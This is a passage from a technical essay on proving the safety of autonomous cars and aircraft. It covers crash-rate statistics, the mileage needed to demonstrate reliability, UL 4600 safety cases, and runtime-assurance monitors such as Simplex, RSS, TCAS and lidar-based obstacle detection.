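Tesla reports miles between collisions for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in the open NHTSA investigation. In November 2025, Tesla's safety page listed about five million miles between major collisions with the system on, compared with roughly 700,000 for the average US driver. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, and it includes crashes in which the system switched off up to five seconds before impact.

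These numbers measure a car and an attentive driver together. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian the cameras missed, no collision is counted. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves in heavy rain or on a confusing street. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, which makes the comparison more favorable to Tesla. To separate these effects, an analyst would need the mileage by city, road type and weather, along with a record of every intervention, but Tesla's page did not include this data.

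Driverless Tesla taxis would be easier to compare, but only if their mileage were known. US rules require operators to report crashes but generally not miles (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), so outsiders can be unable to calculate a crash rate even when an operator fully complies. In the federal files for 2025, Tesla's descriptions of its crashes were also blacked out as confidential business information. Jang's method needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types rather than their frequency, so it cannot be used to judge whether a fleet crashes too often.

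### The safety case and UL 4600

Before each release, Waymo claims in a safety case that the car is safe enough to launch. It uses its crash statistics afterwards to check the process, not as proof of that claim. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such a safety case should contain.

UL 4600 prescribes no sensor, algorithm or test mileage. The developer builds the argument from claims and evidence, as in AMLAS. For example, a developer might claim that the car can stop for a pedestrian in low sun, and support this with track tests, recorded drives and an analysis of braking distance. The developer must consider the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, from unusual clothing to faulty maintenance. The developer may dismiss some items as irrelevant, but must give a reason. An assessor independent of the development team then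 checks the safety case for gaps.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. For the low-sun claim, an indicator could be how often the car first detects a pedestrian when it is already too close to stop. If the safety case allows one late detection per million miles and the fleet records five, the developer has to find out which part of the argument was wrong, even if nobody was hurt. Late detections are far more frequent than deaths, so they can expose a perception problem much sooner.

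But UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, and an assessor who finds the argument complete has not measured how safe the vehicle is. A developer can write a persuasive safety case around a wrong assumption if the assessor shares it. Service data are the main protection against that, so the third view needs both a safety case and service data.

### How road rules use this evidence

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires both kinds of evidence. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, and put the vehicle through track and road tests. After approval, it must monitor the fleet and report safety problems.

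Britain uses a stricter human benchmark than the crash studies do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must set safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. A government authority will authorise each type of vehicle, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. In June 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026. Waymo has named London as one of its first two European cities. The standard is attractive in principle but hard to apply to a crash record, because Waymo could not find mileage figures for careful drivers.

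The United States has no equivalent approval. Automated cars are subject to the self-certification and recalls described earlier, as well as state law. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would undergo independent assessment and report regularly. Early in 2026 a House subcommittee took up a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would require a safety case. For now, the US framework relies more than the other two on what happens after the cars are on the road.

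### How many miles without a failure

A crash record supports a claim about safety only if it is long enough. Suppose that a vehicle has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with confidence 1 − α that the true rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no higher than α. A vehicle with a fatality rate of p would then have had little chance of passing. Setting e^(−pn) equal to α gives

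n = ln(1/α) / p.

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. The earlier example of a detector that finds every aircraft in 3,000 encounters uses the same rule.

The US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million vehicle miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.26, the formula requires about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven further than that, but it cannot use the result. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. With one fatal crash in the count, whoever caused it, the required distance rises to about 376 million miles. Human drivers would have had only three or four deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles at the national rate, so Waymo is right to publish no separate result for fatalities.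 (The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which makes it a poor match for a city fleet.)

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the lower death rate of 2013, they got 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to collect. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety before launch by test driving alone and need other methods.

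Fleets have since grown well beyond the one in their example. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but the 8.8 billion miles would still take 44 years. An improvement can be shown sooner for less severe crashes because they happen more often. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, so about 14 million miles without one would show an improvement. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks.

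### Why aircraft need a different argument

The same formula requires three billion flight hours without a failure to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log them. The death rate with human drivers on US roads is about 380 per billion hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. A record long enough to compare a robotaxi with human drivers is therefore hundreds of times too short for the aviation limit.

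Three billion hours is already close to the best case. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying an emergency-braking network to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing it on randomly altered images and applying Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the generalisation bound given earlier. They point out that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not calculate it. If the sample contains no failures, the inequality gives

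n = ln(1/α) / (2p²).

At their confidence level of 99 per cent, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a million images a second would need 73,000 years. The zero-failure formula gives 4.6 billion for the same claim, which is 500 million times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality requires a much larger sample because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, however much it varies, and does not use the fact that rare failures have very low variance.

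Levy and Perl reduce the work by fitting a normal curve to the network's scores and reading the failure probability from its tail. They must then assume the tail is accurate, because no feasible sample contains enough one-in-a-billion events to check it. Their target is also a failure rate per operating hour, but their test measures failures per altered image, and a camera can take 100,000 images in an hour. This kind of sampling can still be useful for much higher failure rates.

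Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish such low rates by testing software as a black box. They also examined the obvious shortcuts. Testers can record how the time between failures grows as programmers remove faults and then extend the trend, but nothing in the data shows that the trend will continue far beyond it. Running several programs side by side helps only if they fail independently, and independence is just as hard to test at these rates.

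In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an assessor initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, then sees the system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After a million hours without failure, the chance of another million is one in two, but the chance of another billion is only about one in a thousand. To be confident of a billion hours, the assessor must either have seen many billions already or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody can know in advance that a particular system is this reliable, not that such systems cannot exist.

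Simulation can add test hours cheaply, but those hours count as evidence only if the simulator produces the rare scenes that make the network fail, and produces them as often as they occur in reality. Showing this requires separate evidence and is no easier than listing everything that might cause a detector to make mistakes.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but robotaxi operators regularly update their software. Under a strict reading of that assumption, each update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero. Levy and Perl accept this for their own certificates and require a new test after every material update.

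Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent software accounts for most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly, and that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology. Pooling is reasonable if the question is whether Waymo's way of developing and releasing software has led to fewer crashes. The pooled record is much weaker evidence that next week's release is safe, since that release may contain a fault that no earlier version had. Waymo relies on its safety case to judge a new release.

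Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors carry evidence forward without assuming that the new version is as good as the old one. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, which few assessors can justify. The conservative method, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have applied to autonomous vehicles, needs only a single statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than ε". It then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with the statement. For a target rate p, this prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

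If θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, the number of failure-free miles needed becomes

n = [ ln((1 − α)/α) − ln(θ/(1 − θ)) ] / (p − ε).

If p is the human death rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the vehicle's death rate is at most ε needs about 66 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at most p. With no prior, the assessor would need 240 million. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent sure needs 260 million, slightly more than with no prior, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated.

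Suppose the old software's record justifies 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is at most half the human rate. Engineers replace it with a new version that they are 90 per cent sure is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, which leaves 85 per cent confidence, before the new version has driven a mile, that its death rate is also at most half the human rate. It then needs about 190 million failure-free miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer than human drivers. If the engineers are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, about 31 million miles are enough.

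Nearly all the saving therefore depends on how well the engineers can justify their confidence in the update. They may have good grounds for trusting a corrected map, but trust in a retrained network is much harder to justify, since retraining can change the output for any image, including scenes the old version handled correctly. Replaying recorded drives through the new version helps, but only for situations the fleet has already encountered.

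The method does not make the aviation target practical to demonstrate either. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that a detector fails less than once in ten billion hours would still need 830 million hours without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

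## The case for a simple certified monitor over an untrusted network

A failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low to verify by testing if everything depends on one component. Suppose that an aircraft's network issues a dangerous command at most once in 100,000 hours, and that a separate monitor fails to stop at most one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure formula given earlier, 300,000 hours without a dangerous command would support the network's rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 30,000 realistic emergencies without a miss would do the same for the monitor's. A hundred aircraft flying day and night could log the 300,000 hours in about four months, whereas testing the one-in-a-billion target directly would take three billion hours.

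Supporters of the fourth view therefore seek the highest level of certification only for a monitor that checks each of the network's actions, a fallback that takes over if a check fails, and the switch between the network and the fallback. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It also removes the single point of failure, since an accident now takes two failures.

### Why checking is easier than choosing

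Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) with the example of sorting a list. A programmer has a fast sorting routine that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is easy to verify. The program can run the fast routine, check that the result is in order, and use the slow routine if it isn't. For a list of 1,000 numbers the check takes 999 comparisons, while a simple sorting routine may need almost 500,000. (The program also has to make sure that the fast routine has not lost or altered any numbers.)

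In driving, it is also easier to check an action than to choose one. A planner has to weigh the route, the lanes, passenger comfort and what a dozen other road users may do next, while a monitor only has to work out whether the car could still stop after the proposed action. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues use this difference to keep the trusted base small. The trusted base is the part of a system on which its safety depends, and anything outside it can fail without causing an accident.

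The size of the trusted base matters because verification is expensive. Chow and colleagues report that NASA's flight software has cost more than $1,000 per line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code, spent 25 to 30 person-years writing about 200,000 lines of proof for it. At that rate, a 500-line monitor would take one person 15 to 18 months. Nobody can make such an estimate for a pedestrian detector, because there is no specification to prove it against.

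A simple monitor also fits existing standards. A rule such as "brake if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance" is easy to trace and test, so DO-178C applies to it without the substitute methods that a network needs.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Sha and his colleagues had developed the underlying design, called Simplex, in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while a plant or vehicle was running. A high-performance controller normally controls the system, and engineers may build it with methods that are hard to verify. A conservatively built high-assurance controller runs alongside it and takes over when the system approaches a state from which it could not recover. Chow and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its main flight controller is complex, but a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within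 the limits of that simpler design.

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard in 2017. ASTM F3269-17 describes how a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep an unmanned aircraft within safe limits when it has "complex functions", a term that includes neural networks. A 2021 revision extended the standard beyond unmanned aircraft.

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace (2020) writes that the standard also aims to let the FAA accept a monitor and architecture as sufficient, so that the manufacturer can keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would largely solve the problem of updates described in the previous section, because the safety argument would still hold after retraining as long as the monitor, switch and fallback stayed the same.

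A monitor can reduce the demands on the network further in cars than in aircraft. ISO 26262 lets engineers place an ASIL D requirement entirely on the monitor and develop the other component under ordinary quality management, with no safety level, if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. Under ARP4754A, the corresponding aviation guidance, a function whose failure would be catastrophic must still reach at least level C, even if its monitor is at level A.

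Under that rule, a monitor might still bring an autonomous traffic detector down to level C, which is within EASA's initial limit. It is unclear whether EASA would accept a separate monitor as a reason for the lower level.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. Ten times a second, the sensors take a measurement and the network proposes a steering angle and an acceleration. The monitor reads the car's speed and the distance to the lorry, and calculates where the car would be at the next check if it carried out the proposal. It then calculates whether the fallback, in this case straight-line braking, could still stop the car from there. If so, the switch passes the network's command to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, it passes on the fallback's command.

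The stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2b),

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and b is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 6 metres before it starts to slow down and another 33.3 metres while braking, or 39.3 metres in all. Suppose the network keeps proposing to drive on at the same speed.

| Gap at this check | Gap at the next check if the car drives on | Distance needed to stop | Command passed on |
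|---|---|---|---|
| 44.5 m | 42.5 m | 39.3 m | The network's |
| 42.5 m | 40.5 m | 39.3 m | The network's |
| 40.5 m | 38.5 m | 39.3 m | The fallback's: brake |

The car stops 1.2 metres short of the lorry. If the monitor had checked only the current gap, it would have counted 40.5 metres as enough and started braking one check later, and the car would have hit the lorry at about 11 km/h. The switching point has to depend on what the fallback can still achieve, because a monitor that waits until an accident is visibly under way acts too late to prevent it.

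Simplex states this condition in general terms. The designer defines a safe region, the set of all collision-free states, and within it a smaller recovery region. From any state in the recovery region, the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a proposed action only if the next state will be in the recovery region. The car starts in this region, and at every check either the network's action or the fallback keeps it there, so it never leaves. This holds for any network, including one that always proposes the worst possible action.

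The guarantee depends on the measurements and on the fallback. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car in the example starts braking at 40.5 metres and still hits the lorry at about 40 km/h. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold on wet roads has to either assume the weaker braking all the time, which raises the stopping distance to 56 metres, or measure the grip of the road, which makes the monitor more complicated. Earlier braking also means more unnecessary interventions.

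The monitor must also eventually return control to the network. If it did so as soon as the gap exceeded the limit by a centimetre, control could switch back and forth several times a second, so designers usually require a larger margin first.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Most of the time the vehicle ahead is moving, and the necessary gap then depends on what that vehicle might do. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for this in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

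d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at b or harder.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, and the rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². If it then brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 16.5 metres. If the front car can also brake at only 6 m/s², about 8 metres is enough. For a stationary object, the formula gives 41.5 metres, slightly more than the earlier example because the rear car may accelerate during the delay.

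RSS has further rules for sideways distances, right of way and places where a parked van might hide a pedestrian. When a distance becomes unsafe, the car must make a "proper response", such as braking at b or harder. If every road user obeyed the rules and the assumed limits held, no collision would occur. A car that obeys the rules can still be hit by someone who doesn't, and Mobileye also intends the rules to settle who is to blame for a crash.

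Choosing values for a, b and B is partly a social decision. Very cautious values leave gaps that other drivers will cut into, and bold ones fail when the car ahead has better brakes than expected. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate. It doesn't prescribe the values or the formula, so two carmakers could both follow it and keep different distances.

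RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors also often check a system's decisions but assume that its perception of the surroundings is correct. In Tempe, an RSS check on Uber's own list of objects would probably have found nothing wrong until about 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. The RSS proof would still have been correct, because it covers only planning. To address this problem, Mobileye builds separate camera and radar–lidar subsystems, which it argues are unlikely to miss the same object.

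### Monitoring a network that steers an aircraft

Runway taxiing has been a common test case for runtime assurance because the hazard is easy to define and stopping is usually safe. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network, developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. A controller uses the estimate to steer.

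In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) tried to predict when TaxiNet would fail. They ran 500 taxiing simulations in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the cloud, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. They then used a learning program to build a decision tree from the results, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions. The tree was meant to raise an alarm several time steps before the aircraft strayed, so that a fallback had time to correct its course.

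The first tree used only the weather, the time and the starting position, and it raised the alarm mainly on clear afternoons. The researchers had seen TaxiNet steer the aircraft off the runway in most simulations under those conditions, and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow caused errors. The tree raised far fewer alarms under heavy cloud, when there was no shadow. But the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations near the markings at 1,000 feet, where black skid marks covered the white centreline. The researchers added data on skid marks and trained a second tree. After ten time steps on a stretch with skid marks, this tree switched to the fallback, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. It returned control to TaxiNet once the skid marks ended.

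This monitor is much easier to inspect than TaxiNet because it does not analyse the camera image and an engineer can read the whole tree. But Torfah and colleagues trained it on simulations, so it covers only the conditions they thought to vary, and it missed the skid marks until they added them. They also give no failure rate for the monitored aircraft, and their fallback was a simple controller that imitated a human pilot. A real aircraft would need another source for the locations of skid marks, such as a recent runway survey.

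Collins Aerospace monitored the aircraft's position directly instead of predicting when the network would fail. Its demonstration, as described by Cofer, used a similar camera-based network from Boeing and followed the architecture of ASTM F3269-17. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

- The preferred monitor started from a known position and added up the velocities from a GPS receiver.
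- Another found the painted line in the camera image by detecting edges and patterns. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and could correct the GPS monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations when neither of the others was available.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence. A second component, the contingency manager, used that monitor's estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct.

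The contingency manager applied the switching condition described earlier, since it used both the aircraft's present position and its predicted position after stopping. The slow command gives the manager more time. Suppose an aircraft is drifting off course at an angle of 3 degrees and can brake at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 1.3 metres sideways. From 5 m/s it needs about 6 metres and drifts only 0.3 metres. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft stay on the runway without stopping, while the network gets a chance to recover.

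To test the design, the engineers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to Assured Autonomy, the project's website, the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a simulated defect. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of unnecessary stops, so the experiment shows that the architecture can contain a known kind of failure, but not how reliably.

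It is nevertheless better evidence for the fourth view than the learned decision tree, because the monitors worked without identifying why the network was wrong. A shadow, a skid mark or a bug in the code would each show up as the aircraft moving away from the centreline. The design also relied on the runway's position, which can be surveyed years in advance, and collision avoidance usually has no such fixed reference.

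Other research combines runtime monitoring with the first two views. NASA researchers He and Schumann added a runtime monitor to their analysis of a camera-based centreline tracker to help it meet EASA's assurance objectives. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives, from the safety requirement, conditions that a taxiing network's outputs must satisfy, which a monitor can then check in operation. Some monitors also interpret sensor data themselves. For example, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) takes a consistency check from satellite navigation and applies it to the runway features found by a network.

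### Monitoring a network that avoids other aircraft

Collins later applied the same architecture to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with a test aircraft and a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated an avoidance route. The runtime-assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each route, checked whether the aircraft would stay well clear of each other, and selected a route. The engineers tested the system with various encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

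A separate study shows why a developer would want the backup. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou, a formal verifier, to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A plan selector doesn't need a list of such faults, because it predicts the separation for each new plan.

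The demonstration did not test learned perception, because the intruder's position came from ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position by radio. Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also as the hardest function to verify, and in his 2020 presentation he asked whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They fairly clearly can for an aircraft that broadcasts its position.

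NASA has tested runtime assurance on small drones in flight. Ancel (2024) describes an architecture for urban flights that runs independently of the drone's unassured autopilot. It assesses risk in real time and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

### Layers with a record in service

Airliners have carried a separate collision-avoidance layer for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes and reads the aircraft's altitude from the reply. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left. Two aircraft 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second have 25 seconds. When the time falls below a limit of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS issues an instruction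 to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends.

TCAS does not use the air traffic controller's radar, the flight plan or the pilot's view from the window, so errors in these do not affect it. It could protect an aircraft with a neural traffic detector in the same way, because it detects other aircraft from their transponder replies and doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. It cannot detect a pedestrian, or an aircraft without a working transponder, such as some gliders.

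A second layer also needs clear authority over the first. On 1 July 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to climb and the crew of a cargo Boeing to descend because they were on a collision course near Überlingen in Germany. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The monitor had worked, but the switch between it and the controller was a human crew with contradictory orders. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller.

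The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter goes further and takes the controls. It continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, for example because the pilot has fainted under high acceleration, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is probably the clearest evidence that a monitor with full authority can act late enough for pilots to tolerate it and still prevent a crash. It too protects only against hazards that someone has mapped beforehand.

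### Paired systems in current cars

Several companies now combine a learned driver with a separate checker, but they have published little about how well the checker works. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, runs two sets of driving software side by side. One is a neural network that plans a path directly from sensor data. The other is a classical stack with separate stages, such as detection, prediction and planning, and engineers can trace its decisions. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that an evaluator lets the learned system drive when confidence in the result is high and otherwise falls back on the classical one. The first car with this arrangement is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which still needs a human driver to supervise.

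This resembles Simplex, but the classical stack is a complete driving system, so it is much larger than a monitor that compares two distances, and its detectors may well use neural networks. The switch also depends on a judgement of confidence, and a network can be confident when it is wrong. The testing organisation Euro NCAP has given the CLA five stars, and NVIDIA has announced an independent assessment of its driving software by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. Neither has produced public figures on how often the classical stack catches the learned stack's errors.

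Waymo wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard layer checks the paths its large driving model generates before the car follows them. In earlier safety reports, it described backup collision-avoidance systems that are closer to an independent monitor. They constantly scan the road just ahead of and behind the car, and slow or stop it if the main system fails to respond to an object. Waymo hasn't published the rules these systems apply, how much they share with the main software or how often they intervene. Its cars have hit a utility pole, chains and gates, so the backup does not stop them for every solid object.

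Waymo's low crash rate reflects the whole vehicle, including any backup, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the checker prevents many crashes or almost none. To find out, they would need a log of interventions with the sensor data for each, or tests that disable or corrupt the learned driver, as Collins did with its taxiing network. No carmaker has published such a test for a production vehicle.

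### The dependability argument

The most general defence of this approach is *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California. They argue that classical safety assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for neural networks. They therefore recommend that engineers design the system to rely on the network as little as possible, and surround the network with simpler components that guard against its errors.

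They contrast this dependability perspective with a "trustworthy" one, which tries to assure the network itself through its data, training or mathematical properties. In their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and say that this is the opposite of what is needed. A manufacturer that follows their advice would identify the accident it wants to prevent and the parts of the system that have to work to prevent it before working on the network.

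Whether this succeeds depends on what information the guard needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give a geofence, a boundary that a drone must not cross, as a favourable example. The guard needs only the drone's position and the boundary's coordinates, so engineers can build it by conventional methods and certify it to a high level. An emergency-braking guard in a car must locate other road users, which may require a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems that are "assuredly" guarded from those that are not, and they accept that a guard with learned perception needs some assurance of the network as well. They recommend limiting the trust placed in each learned part of such a guard, for example by using several different ones.

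Regulators have not yet adopted the approach as a complete answer either. The FAA's June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assessed runtime assurance together with contingency management, which means planning what an aircraft does after something goes wrong. The report treats both as ways to reduce risk, but still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

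Chow and colleagues are more sceptical about road vehicles, although their own design starts from the same principle. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be simple enough to verify, prevent collisions across a wide range of conditions and avoid unnecessary braking all at once, because the last two together require sophisticated perception. In the stopped-lorry example, the monitor received the distance to the lorry, but on a real road it would first have to detect the lorry.

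## Can a simple monitor see the hazard?

The easiest way for a monitor to get the distance to a lorry is to read it from the main system's list of objects. But if the main system's network misses the lorry, the list has no entry for it, and the monitor calculates that the road is clear. A monitor that interprets the sensor data itself does not depend on that list, but it needs its own perception system, and perception is the hardest part of the vehicle to certify. Perception errors are common. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, cites a study of nearly 160,000 cases in which a car left automated mode. Perception errors directly caused 21 per cent of them, and most of these were errors in detecting objects.

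A simplified form of perception may not be enough in snow. A lidar measures how far each pulse of light travels before something reflects it, and some pulses bounce off snowflakes just in front of the car. Suppose a monitor brakes when 10 per cent of the lidar points in the lane are closer than the stopping distance. Chow and colleagues point out that a motorcycle may cover less than a tenth of the lane, in which case the monitor wouldn't brake and the car would hit it. With a much lower threshold, the car would brake for snow on an empty road. A filter could separate snowflakes from motorcycles, but it would probably make the monitor too complicated to verify.

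Researchers have tried three ways around this problem. A monitor can detect any solid object in the way without identifying it. The untrusted software can supply evidence that the road is clear, so the monitor only has to check that evidence. Or the monitor can check the network, rather than the road, for signs that the network is about to make a mistake.

### Looking for anything solid

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists what a car needs to know to avoid a collision, which is much less than it needs to know to drive. The car doesn't need to know what each object is, or even where one object ends and the next begins, because it only has to stay out of the space they occupy together. Height matters only if the object might be high enough to pass under. The monitor needs a limit on how much it overestimates distance, because overestimating can cause a collision, while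 underestimating only makes the car slow down too early.

These reduced requirements let them use an existing lidar algorithm, Depth Clustering, that involves no learning. A typical lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a different angle, which rotate together. At every step of the rotation, it records a column of points. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the road and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next:

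α = arctan(Δz / Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height and Δx the horizontal distance between them. On a flat road α is 0 degrees, and on the back of a lorry it is 90. If α changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

Because the rule only compares angles, Bansal and colleagues could prove exactly when it works. The algorithm detects an upright obstacle on a flat road if at least two beams hit it. The slope between those two points is 90 degrees, so α must jump by at least 45 degrees either there or one step earlier. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the slope up from the last point on the road is more than 10 degrees.

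The main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, for example, is 2.18 metres above the road and has 64 lasers spread over 20 degrees. If the lasers were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would hit a wall 30 metres away about 17 centimetres apart, so any obstacle taller than 34 centimetres would reflect at least two beams. A lower obstacle might reflect only one. If that reflection is 13 centimetres up and 50 centimetres beyond the last road point, the slope between the two points is about 15 degrees and the algorithm reports an obstacle. If it is 10 centimetres up and 90 centimetres beyond, the slope is about 6 degrees and the algorithm treats the obstacle as road.

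Further versions of the proof cover sloping surfaces, hills, small errors in the measured distance, and objects with a gap underneath, such as a car body. In the cases Bansal and colleagues plotted for Waymo's sensor, the minimum detectable height stayed below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. A regulator could compare this limit directly with a rule about the smallest obstacle a car must avoid, whereas engineers cannot give such a limit for a pedestrian detector.

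### What the lidar proof assumes

The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid within range returns a measurable reflection. Very dark, transparent or mirror-like surfaces can break this assumption, as can rain, smoke, dust and fog. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam has to hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the main lidar's guarantee starts 6.7 metres from the sensor. Other lidars mounted lower on the car can cover the space closer in.

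From the guaranteed detection range, Bansal and colleagues derive a safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the car's deceleration and L the delay before it brakes, solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

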